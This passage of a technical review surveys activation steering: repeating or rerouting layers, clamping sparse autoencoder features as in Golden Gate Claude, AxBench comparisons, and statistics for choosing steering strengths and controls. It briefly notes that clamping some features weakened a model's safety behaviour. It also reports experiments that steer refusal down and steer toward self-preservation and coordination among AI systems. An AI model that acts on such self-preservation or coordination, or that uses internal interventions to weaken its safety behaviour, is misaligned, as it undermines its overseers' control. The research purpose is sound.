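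Fifty questions are also too few to rule out harm. Even if no answer had changed from right to wrong, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would include none 5% of the time (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Abilities the tests didn't cover could have suffered more.

Choosing the best of many blocks makes the winner look better than it is. If 100 blocks have no effect on a model's true accuracy of 0.48, each block's score on the same 50 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50) ≈ 0.07. The highest of 100 independent scores averages 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, or about 0.66, higher than the 0.64 in the table. The inflation would be smaller in practice because real blocks produce many of the same answers. Retesting the winner on new questions removes the inflation, as described in "Setting the strength and testing the effect".

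### One route for a whole task

A fixed route sends every input through the same sequence of layers. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, search for one such route per task:

1. Start with a table of probabilities for the next step at each point in the model, such as moving to the next layer, jumping back or skipping ahead. The normal order begins as the most likely route.
2. Sample routes from the table and score them on training questions.
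3. Raise the probabilities of the steps that the best routes used, then sample again.
4. Take the most probable routes in the final table and keep the one that scores highest on validation questions.
5. Run that route on the test questions.

The search needs correct answers for the training and validation questions but never uses those for the test questions.

The paper's most prominent result is for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, where one route raised test accuracy from 43.4% to 69.5%. This route runs layers 0 to 7, returns to layer 3 and then continues to the end, for 33 layer runs instead of 28. Over three random seeds, however, the search averaged 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points, against 42.8% for the normal order.

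The repeated block in this route includes layer 6, where repeats ruined Qwen3-8B. The models differ in depth and were tested differently, but a block that is safe to repeat in one model may not be safe in another, even within the same family.

Gains were much smaller in the larger Qwen models. The average gain over 13 benchmarks was 12.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.5 for Qwen3-4B and about 0.8 for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

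DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, gained 13.0 points, but its starting scores look wrong. It got 20.7% on GSM8K and 46.5% on GSM8K-Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions. The other five models all scored lower on the altered questions. Something other than mathematical ability probably lowered its GSM8K score, such as answers that were cut short or that the scoring program couldn't read. A new route through the layers could fix such a problem without improving the reasoning.

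Batorski and colleagues also think that routing mostly brings out answers the model already has. They tracked the probability of the correct answer from layer to layer in Qwen3-1.7B while keeping its written reasoning the same. When the layers ran in their normal order, the probability could rise and then drop near the output, but it stayed high with the new route.

### A route for each input

Different questions may need different routes through the layers, and a search that checks each route against the correct answer can find one that works for most questions. Ziyue Li, Yang Li and Tianyi Zhou built such a search for a method called Polar, and Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced it on six models. For each question, the search runs the model with many combinations of skipped and repeated layers and keeps those that give the right answer. On the easiest of five levels of DART-Math, a set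 of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B answered 48.2% of questions correctly with its layers in the normal order, while the search found at least one successful route for 88.5%. Repeats alone corrected more wrong answers than skips alone.

Nobody could reach 88.5% in real use, because picking the right route requires knowing the answer. Some of the successes are also luck. If ten routes each had an independent 30% chance of being right, at least one would be right on 97% of questions. Štefánik and colleagues used a similar search on a multiple-choice version of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Two thirds of the routes it accepted failed when the options came in a different order. When Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the options in MMLU-Pro, routes that had corrected Qwen3-8B's mistakes did worse than the normal layer order.

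A fairer comparison also gives the unmodified model several attempts. Westerhoff and colleagues took the five fixed routes that had solved the most questions and tested them on new ones. On average, at least one of the five was right 43% of the time, compared with 37% for five random samples from the unmodified model. The advantage is real but much smaller than the search suggests, and a user would still have to pick out the right answer from the five.

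In *Dr.LLM*, Heakl, Gubri and colleagues (2025) keep the language model frozen and train small routers to choose the route without seeing the answer. Each layer has its own router, which averages the model's internal vectors over sections of the prompt and decides once per prompt whether to skip the layer, run it or run it twice. The routers learn from 4,000 routes for questions from DART-Math and ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. An earlier search found these routes using the correct answers.

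Accuracy rose by an average of 2.25 points across six models on new questions from the same two sources, with slightly fewer layer runs, but fell by an average of 0.85 points on eight other benchmarks. The routers' choices matched the searched routes at 96.8% of layers, but running every layer once would have matched them at about 90%.

Two other teams had less success with Dr.LLM. When Batorski and colleagues trained it themselves, average accuracy fell in five of six models. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 75.6% to 69.6%. Štefánik and colleagues trained it on 490 MMLU questions and got an average of 62.3% across seven models, compared with 66.0% when the layers ran in their normal order. Both teams were comparing Dr.LLM with their own methods and may not have tuned it as carefully, but the original paper also reports losses on unfamiliar benchmarks.

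Polar's router did no better when Westerhoff and colleagues examined it. In the original set-up, it raised accuracy only where the prompt often led models to answer in the wrong format. In each of those cases, a single fixed route chosen on validation questions raised accuracy more. With a prompt that prevented the format errors, the router's first choice was always the normal layer order.

Even the fixed routes then gave a clear gain only in Qwen3-32B, where accuracy on the second-easiest level rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. Each answer had a limit of 50 tokens, and the route helped because the model reached its answer within that limit. Anyone who finds a helpful route should therefore rerun the test with a longer limit and a clearer prompt before concluding that the model reasons better.

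Štefánik and colleagues use a few solved examples of the task to choose a route, so they need neither a trained router nor the answers to the test questions. On MMLU, with ten examples per subject, the chosen route scored higher than the normal order in two of seven models and lower in the other five, with the largest drop, 13 points, in Qwen3-8B. They then used the new route only when it made the model sufficiently more confident in its answer. With this rule, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average and never fell by more than 0.1 points.

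On ARC-AGI, the same approach without the confidence rule raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 27.1% to 42.9%, using two or three examples per puzzle. None of the corrections that held up used only skips. Qwen3-8B fell from 73.3% to 69.9% on the same puzzles. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that routing helps when a model is good enough to learn from the examples but often fails when its layers run in their normal order.

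## Amplifying features found by sparse autoencoders

Neurons, attention heads, experts and layers are parts of the model itself, but amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature means running the autoencoder alongside the model. Researchers accept the extra work because features are usually easier to interpret than neurons and don't simply duplicate individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and found that for 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

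### Clamping one feature

The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream at Claude's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. To amplify one of them, the team repeated four steps at every token:

1. Encode the residual vector x, which gives a coefficient f for each feature.
2. Compute the reconstruction x̂ from these coefficients, and the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
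3. Set the chosen feature's coefficient to k, a multiple of the highest value it reached on the autoencoder's training data.
4. Decode the altered coefficients, add e back and pass the result to the next layer.

With the error added back, these steps give the same result as the clamping formula introduced earlier, where d is the feature's direction:

x′ = x̂ + (k − f) · d + e = x + (k − f) · d

Setting k equal to f therefore returns the original vector exactly, so any change in the output comes from the clamp. Without the error e, the model would lose everything that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which could be up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations, since the three autoencoders explained at least 65%. The model would then behave differently even if no feature were amplified.

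Templeton and colleagues usually clamped a feature to between −10 and 10 times its maximum. To get interesting results, they typically had to go outside the range the feature reaches on ordinary text. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, and a clamp raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Normalisation may be part of the reason, as with layers repeated too many times.

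At high strengths, clamping a feature is almost the same as adding a steering vector. If M is the feature's maximum activation, clamping the feature to 10M adds between 9M and 10M times d, depending on how active it already was. Clamping it to M adds between zero and M times d, so the difference between the two methods matters more at low strengths.

### Golden Gate Claude

The table gives some of the effects that the team reported. The strengths are multiples of each feature's maximum.

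| Feature | Strength | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | It mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Errors in code | 3 | It made up an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | It gave the result that faulty code would have produced without the fault |
| Addition | 5 | It treated a function that multiplies 1 and 2 as adding them, and answered 3 |

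Clamping some other features weakened the model's safety behaviour. In the addition example, the clamp changed the digit in the model's answer and also led the model to explain, wrongly, that the function returned a sum. These individual examples don't show how often each clamp works.

The team also compared features with steering vectors made from one or two examples of each concept. In seven cases where clamping a feature had worked, the vector worked about as well in two and failed in five. This choice of cases favours the features, and the team notes that vectors made from more examples might do as well or better.

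In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up on its public website for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* doesn't specify how strongly the feature was amplified, but it describes how the bridge appeared in unrelated answers. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

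Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The edit sets only one coefficient out of millions, but its effect on behaviour was not precise, because the clamp also switched the feature on where the bridge was irrelevant. Multiplying the feature's activation by a gain would probably not have affected the answer to the pelican question, since the feature would have been inactive there.

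### Features that shifted other biases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) moved from individual examples to benchmarks. The study varied the strength of each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from −20 to 20 in the same model. It measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. It also measured 11 kinds of social bias, nine of them with BBQ, a question-answering test for social stereotypes.

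For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal at strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA were similar. If these strengths are in the same units as in the earlier paper, the clamp that made Claude identify itself as a bridge was twice the upper limit of this range. These tests may also miss some damage within the range, since the persona study by Izawa and colleagues showed that a model's MMLU score can stay stable while its text becomes incoherent.

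Within the safe range, some features changed biases other than the ones they are named for. Raising a feature called "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. The figures for political answers appear to be percentage points, since the study describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a 25% decrease.

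The 29 features and 11 kinds of bias give 319 combinations, and each accuracy estimate uses only ten sampled answers per question. A few of the smaller unexpected shifts could therefore be noise, although a shift of 21.6 points is less likely to be.

More encouragingly, turning up the feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" or the one for "neutrality and impartiality" tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, without changing accuracy on BBQ. Accuracy matters here because a model that answers at random can look unbiased. A third feature, for political neutrality, raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic reads 50% as neutral, but guessing between two options would give the same figure, so this result is harder to interpret.

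Methods other than feature steering may also cause unexpected shifts. In a small preliminary comparison on the abortion and immigration questions, the study found that prompts had similar side effects.

### AxBench

The Claude studies leave open whether amplifying features works better than easier ways of changing a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* with 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. The concepts came from existing labels for sparse autoencoder features in these models. For each concept, they asked the model to follow ordinary instructions while one of the methods being compared pushed it to include the concept.

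A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three scores makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well if its outputs discuss the concept but don't answer the request. The team chose the best strength for each concept using five instructions and tested it on five others.

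They also used AUROC to measure how well each method detects a concept in text. The table shows both measures averaged over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
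| Autoencoder feature chosen by its activations | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. The difference of averages is the usual way to compute a steering vector. Two other forms of fine-tuning scored 0.676 and 0.741, although the team tested one of them only on the smaller model.

Amplifying autoencoder features gave an average overall score of 0.165. A response without a zero on any of the three ratings scores at least 1 overall, so at most 16.5% of responses avoided a zero. The rest left out the concept, ignored the instruction or weren't fluent. By the same reasoning, at least 45% of responses avoided a zero with prompting.

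This comparison partly tests the labels, because if a label is wrong, the autoencoder method amplifies a feature for something else, while the other methods learn the labelled concept directly from examples or a prompt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the poor result. For the smaller model, they also had to use autoencoders trained on the model before instruction tuning.

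The supervised methods in AxBench had 144 examples per concept, while the features needed none. This may explain why an average-based vector outperformed features there but usually did worse than them in Claude, where it was computed from one or two examples. Autoencoders still have an advantage when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. AxBench gives little reason to use a feature when someone already has a concept in mind and can write a prompt.

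Wu and colleagues added the feature's direction at a chosen strength instead of clamping the feature. Adding and clamping are nearly equivalent at strengths well above the feature's maximum activation, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could matter for concepts that needed little strength.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

The last three rows of the AxBench table show that a method can be good at detecting concepts but poor at steering. Using the training examples to choose the features whose activity best matched each concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method and was among the worst at steering. The hallucination neurons had a similar problem.

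The reason is that a feature, like a neuron, has separate input and output vectors, and its label describes only the input side. In the Claude autoencoders, the encoder calculates

f = max(0, w · x + b)

so the vector w and the constant b determine when the feature is active. A clamp adds (k − f) · d, so the vector d determines what amplification puts into the residual stream. People or language models write the label by reading texts on which f is high. Training does connect the two vectors, because d has to help reconstruct activations on which f is high. But this says nothing about how later layers will use d.

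A feature that is active inside quotation marks might be labeled "quoted speech". If later layers use it mainly to predict the closing quotation mark, amplifying it will end quotations early rather than produce more speech.

Templeton and colleagues compared each feature's activation on two prompts with how much removing the feature changed the output. The correlation was only about 0.12. A gradient-based estimate, which takes the later layers into account, had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of removal. These results indicate that a highly active feature can have little influence on the output, although the experiment covered only two prompts and removed features rather than amplifying them.

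A label also identifies a feature's topic without indicating which way amplifying the feature will shift the model's behaviour. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature raised the bias score, although the name could suggest that it makes a model more careful about gender bias. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. The name was accurate in that the feature was active on discussions of gender bias, but such discussions include both criticism and examples of it.

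A feature's label may also fail to describe what the feature does when strongly amplified. The label is based on texts where the feature's topic comes up and the feature is active at or below its usual maximum. Clamping the feature at five times that maximum sets it to a value that appeared in none of those texts, even when the model is answering questions about unrelated topics. Sometimes the label is still a good guide, as it was for the bridge, but one can find out only by amplifying the feature and examining the output.

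### Choosing features by their effect

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that steering works better when researchers choose features by their effect on the output rather than by the inputs that activate them. On this view, AxBench underestimated autoencoders because it relied on the features' labels. They proposed an output score to identify features suitable for steering.

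In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used this score in a new test on Gemma-2-9B and replaced the labels with topic tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums. Users choose these tags, such as "baseball", for their own questions. For each post, Jørgensen and Hansen calculated the share of tokens on which each feature was active, then matched features to tags. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

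Steering with features from several forums scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, which was around 0.6 for this model. Autoencoder features had scored 0.14 to 0.19 in the original test. Prompting still scored higher than steering. The team had tuned the procedure on one layer and seven of the forums, so the other layer and the other four forums served as a check.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new tags are simpler, and prompting also scored higher with them than with the old labels, so LoRA would probably have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, whereas AxBench sampled 500 concepts from a much longer list. Their result shows that some features steer well, but those features may not include the concept a person needs.

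The features nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap in the overall score must come from the ratings for following instructions and fluency. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as controlled damage to the model that makes it less useful in production. They see more value in it for research, where amplifying a feature can test whether its label is right.

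Jørgensen and Hansen's results give only modest support to the proposal by Arad and colleagues. Leaving out the output score made steering only slightly worse, so most of the improvement came from the rest of their procedure, even though it relied only on when features were active. Better labels can't fully explain the improvement, because in another comparison the selected features steered better than a random set even when both kept their old labels.

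One possible explanation is that matching features to the topic of a whole post excludes those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. The remaining features may be more likely to produce a topic as well as detect it. If so, a feature's activity can be a useful guide to its effect when people have labelled long examples, but less useful when an automatic label describes a few short excerpts. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of label on the same features, with and without the output score, for concepts chosen in advance.

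## Setting the strength and testing the effect

Too high a strength ruins the text, as the clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet showed. Researchers therefore try a range of strengths, choose the best using one data set, and confirm that same strength on another. The most detailed work on this procedure uses steering vectors, mostly in open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and only part of it applies to individual components.

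### Sweeping the strength

A sweep runs the model at a series of strengths, including one that leaves the model unchanged, and measures the intended effect and the quality of the text at each. Plotting both measurements against strength gives the response curve.

Raw strengths aren't comparable between layers or models, because the vectors in the residual stream differ in length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. For a gain g on a component with output c, the same ratio is

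relative size = |g − 1| · (average length of c) / (average length of x)

If a head's output is 2% as long as x, a gain of 3 changes x by 4% of its length. The same gain on a feed-forward block whose output is 20% as long as x changes it by 40%.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) sets this ratio at about 15%, following earlier work, but such a rule is only a starting point. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model in that study showed no decline at nearly twice the chosen strength, while an 8-billion-parameter model with differently built vectors did decline at high strengths. The sweep on the smaller model used only 20 questions, so it could have missed a modest decline.

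Testing every candidate at many strengths takes a lot of compute. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a shortcut for sparse autoencoder features. The team tried 1,000 features at a single strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, and kept the 40 with the strongest effect. They then tried 15 strengths for each and chose the highest that kept the incoherence score at or below 10%. The shortcut can miss a feature that needs a strength above 0.4 or one that already makes the text incoherent at 0.4.

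### Plateaus, reversals and collapse

Xu and colleagues, whose formula covers both steering and fine-tuning, found that the effects of steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuned weight changes vary with strength in similar ways in two models. The log-odds of the intended answer over its opposite rise almost linearly at small strengths, then level off. The log-odds of giving a valid answer of either kind are highest near zero strength and fall as the strength moves away from zero in either direction. A gain is also a scaled weight change, so its curve may look similar, but Xu and colleagues scaled learned changes, not the components already in the model.

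Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived several of these shapes for a simplified model and checked them on eleven language models. Near zero, the model's average loss at predicting the next token increases with the square of the strength α:

increase in loss ≈ k · α², with k ≥ 0

If the effect grows in proportion to α, doubling a small strength doubles the effect but quadruples the loss. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly, in which case any change can only make its average prediction worse. Individual abilities may still improve. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that weak steering raised some unrelated scores and that reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains.

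A plateau at high strength can mean that the output no longer depends on the prompt. When αv is much longer than everything else in the residual stream, the final normalisation leaves little except v, and the logits approach the same values for every input. Comparing the output on unrelated prompts tests for this. The same happens with a large gain, except that c takes the place of v. A neuron always writes along the same output vector u, so the prompt can affect only whether the neuron is active and with which sign. A head's output can point in different directions for different prompts, so some dependence on the prompt may remain.

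A flat stretch can also have other causes. At low strengths, sampled text can look unchanged while the probability of the intended words rises, as it did for the religion words promoted through chosen experts. A curve also flattens when nearly every answer already shows the behaviour. Recording probabilities as well as text helps distinguish these cases.

A reversal means that more strength produces less of the intended effect. In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, most tokens related to the target rise in probability, peak and then fall as a few others become dominant. In theory, the probability of the target as a whole should keep rising, but in some experiments punctuation became the most likely output and the target appeared less in the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar reversal for personality traits, with trait scores peaking at low to moderate strengths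 while coherence and relevance fell throughout. There's no reason to use a strength beyond the peak, since a lower one gives the same effect with less damage.

The upper limit of the search is the strength at which the model's output becomes repetitive or broken. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding that limit first, then choosing the strength below it that gives the largest effect while keeping quality loss under a set cap, such as a maximum increase in prediction loss.

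Plotting the controls on the same graph also helps. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares its curves for reducing sycophancy with those of ten random vectors, leaving out settings where the text degraded. In a Gemma model, the chosen vectors' curve moved outside the random vectors' range at a strength of 1,000 and was furthest from it at 2,000. The random vectors' effects also changed with strength, so testing them at only one strength could have been misleading.

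### Freezing the choice

The strength that scores best in a sweep does so partly by luck, as the 50-question tests of repeated layers showed, and the same is true of the component chosen. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activations of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B that it had linked to sycophancy. On the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, the model then corrected 14 false premises, up from 9. Even if no answer got worse, five changes in one direction give p = 0.06 on an exact test, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The improvement also held on 50 prompts that had not been used to find the neurons. The largest effect was in Qwen3.5-2B, where corrections rose from 52% to 88% and sycophantic answers fell from 16 to 1 out of 50.

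Raj applied a stricter version of this procedure to steering vectors in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions: Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction by operators, favouring the model's own survival, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. Each test question offered two answers, and the score was the probability of the one that showed the behaviour. The procedure had five steps:

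1. Divide the examples of each behaviour into three sets, and build the steering vector from the first.
2. Use the second set to choose a layer, first scanning every layer and then trying strengths from −2 to 2 in nine neighbouring ones.
3. At the chosen layer, measure accuracy on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Rule out every strength that exceeds the capability budget.
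4. Of the strengths that remain, keep the one with the largest effect on the second set. If no change is both useful and allowed, the strength stays at 0.
5. Freeze everything, then test the behaviour on the third set and the capabilities on new questions from the same benchmarks. A failure doesn't lead to another choice.

The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. For each benchmark, Raj computed a 95% interval for the change in accuracy by resampling the questions 10,000 times. A strength was within budget only if

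the lowest of the three lower bounds ≥ −budget

This rule is strict because it requires evidence that the loss is small, and not only a small measured loss.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) gave 56 combinations at each budget. A frozen setting passed if, on new data, its effect on the behaviour was clearly above zero and it again met the budget.

| Budget | Settings with a nonzero strength | Passed on new data | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
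|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The effects themselves were reliable. The 109 different interventions that the procedure selected raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 effects held up, but only nine settings met the budget again. At the 3-point budget, 48 of 55 effects held up and 44 settings met the budget again.

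The results by model are less stable. Mistral had the best record at 1 point, passing with four of five settings, and the worst at 3 points, with eight of 14. These counts are too small to show which models are easier to steer safely.

### Failing a budget through noise

A tight budget can reject an intervention that does no harm. The following calculation is an illustration and comes from no experiment. Suppose an intervention flips 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions between right and wrong, half in each direction, so that accuracy stays the same. Counting each question as +1, −1 or 0 gives a variance of 0.05 per question, and the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is

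± 1.96 · √(0.05 / 1500) ≈ ± 0.011

The lower bound is about −1.1 points, so the intervention fails a 1-point budget through noise alone. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take

0.05 · (1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 7,700 questions

Raj's held-out sets had 1,500 questions for MMLU, 1,500 for HellaSwag and 1,172 for ARC-Challenge. ARC-Challenge has only 2,590 questions even with those used for selection included, so testing against a limit this tight requires a larger benchmark.

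A harmless intervention is more likely to fail by chance when it must pass all three benchmarks. If errors on the three held-out sets are independent, an intervention that flips 2% of answers and causes no real loss would meet a 1-point budget on all three about 41% of the time, which is close to the 37.5% in the table. The low pass rate at 1 point therefore isn't good evidence of real damage, and Raj also warns that it may partly reflect wide intervals. At 3 points, the same intervention would almost always pass, so failures there are more likely to come from real losses.

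The share of flipped answers is worth publishing alongside the net change. Readers can use it to calculate how many questions a given budget requires and to detect changes that cancel out in the accuracy score.

### After the choice was frozen

Settings that met the budget on three benchmarks still reduced performance on other tests. Raj tested the settings frozen at the 3-point budget on GSM8K, the school maths problems, and on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 6.6% on WikiText-2, with larger increases at larger relative strengths (a rank correlation of 0.82).

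The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The average decline across all 56 is more convincing, but every case used the same questions, so the exact figure could differ on another set. GSM8K also requires a written solution, while the protected benchmarks only compare fixed answers. Small errors could accumulate over a long solution without affecting a multiple-choice score.

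Testing on free text revealed more problems. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated answers on a scale from 0 to 4, using 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. It was not told which model or setting had produced each answer.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

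Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly raised the hallucination score, although the same kind of setting had worked on two-option questions. Raj didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones. In Llama 3.1, some answers also didn't end within the 4,096-token limit, a failure that can't show up on two-option questions. This happened on seven of 24 prompts when steering against refusal and on five of 24 when steering towards hallucination.

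Transfer to other questions was mixed. On TruthfulQA, seven of eight frozen hallucination settings moved the answers in the intended direction. For sycophancy, Raj built vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political ones, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases but statistically clear in only nine. In cases where the effect was clear on the original kind of question, a median of 46.5% of it carried over to the other kind.

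Steering one behaviour also changed others. Raj measured 1,176 such effects and compared each with the cosine between the two behaviours' vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine weakly predicted the direction of the effect (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04).

### What carries over to components

The same methods for separating data, freezing choices and calculating budgets apply to any intervention, but Raj cautions that the pass rates may not hold for larger models, mixture-of-experts models or other ways of intervening. Components also differ from steering vectors in ways that could raise or lower the rates.

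Multiplying a component's activation has no effect where the component is inactive, so it might not disturb unrelated tasks that a steering vector would. But a search through thousands of neurons is more likely to find one that scores well by chance than a search through about 30 layers. The measured effect could therefore drop more for components than for steering vectors between the data set used for selection and the one used for testing.

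The choice of strengths to test also depends on the operation. Adding a bias to an expert's router score has no effect until the expert is selected, so evenly spaced strengths may miss the important range. A layer can only be repeated a whole number of times. The steering results apply more closely to strong clamps, which act almost like steering vectors.

### What each control rules out

A held-out test shows that an effect is repeatable but not that the chosen component causes it, so controls are used to rule out some other explanations.

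| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Number and type of components | Changing any such group would do |
| Equal-sized disturbance | Length of the change to the residual stream | Any change this large would do |
| Shuffled labels | Examples and method of selection | The effect comes from the method or the texts, not the behaviour |
| Equal disruption of unrelated output | Average change in predictions on other prompts | Anything that disturbs the model this much would do |
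| A plain prompt | The behaviour requested | The change requires access to the model's internals |

*Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) compared amplifying chosen neurons with amplifying random ones in three models that process sound. Amplifying random neurons gave a small improvement, far less than amplifying the same number of chosen neurons. Amplifying the whole layer that contained most of the chosen neurons gave no improvement, even at the best gain, so the choice of neurons within the layer mattered. The work on shortening a model's reasoning found a similar difference between chosen and random experts.

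Using the same number of random neurons doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because they may write much less to the residual stream than the chosen ones. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives an example from the training of a 51-million-parameter model. When the team enlarged one channel (a single entry of the model's internal vectors) that already had extreme values, further training removed 73% of the excess, compared with about 20% for a small random channel. The channel's size explained the difference, since training removed 71% when the team enlarged the 16 largest channels together by a matching amount.

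*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a better-matched random control for an experiment that removes 1,000 individual weights. Each random set has as many weights from each matrix, and from each of ten ranges of magnitude, as the set being tested. One could similarly match random neurons to the chosen ones by layer and by the typical length of each neuron's contribution.

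Matching by disruption compares what the changes do to the output instead of how large they are. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, one computes

disruption = average of Σ p(token) · ln(p(token) / p′(token))

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the change. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Stoehr and colleagues used to train their gains. One then adjusts the strength of each random control until its disruption matches that of the real intervention.

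Raj ran 20 controls of each kind for every frozen steering vector. The real vector beat nearly all of its equal-sized random controls in 96% of cases, its controls with equal disruption in 84% and its shuffled-label controls in 73%. The average effect of every kind of control was close to zero, but the spread of the effects matters more. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so strong effects in both directions can cancel out in the average.

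### Controls that are too weak or too close

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much can be learned about a steering vector from a control. Its vector made Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's false claim, raising the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 4.23. The study compared this vector with 960 control directions, all matched for disruption. A third were fully random, and another third were random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. The rest came from shuffled labels, made by reversing each pair of examples with probability one half before averaging the differences.

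| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Controls above 4.23 | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main directions of activity | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Fully random directions are a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the real vector, so beating them only shows that the real vector works better than unrelated directions. Even so, random directions produced 26% of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73%. Many different directions would therefore have beaten random ones, so this comparison doesn't show that the chosen direction is the model's own representation of the behaviour.

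Shuffled labels had the opposite problem, because many of the resulting vectors were too similar to the real one. If every pair of examples gave exactly the same difference, each shuffled vector would point either along the real vector or directly against it. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is roughly

(typical length of a pair's difference along the real vector) / (typical length of the whole difference)

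The formula gives 0.61 here, against a measured 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce it, since the number of pairs cancels out.

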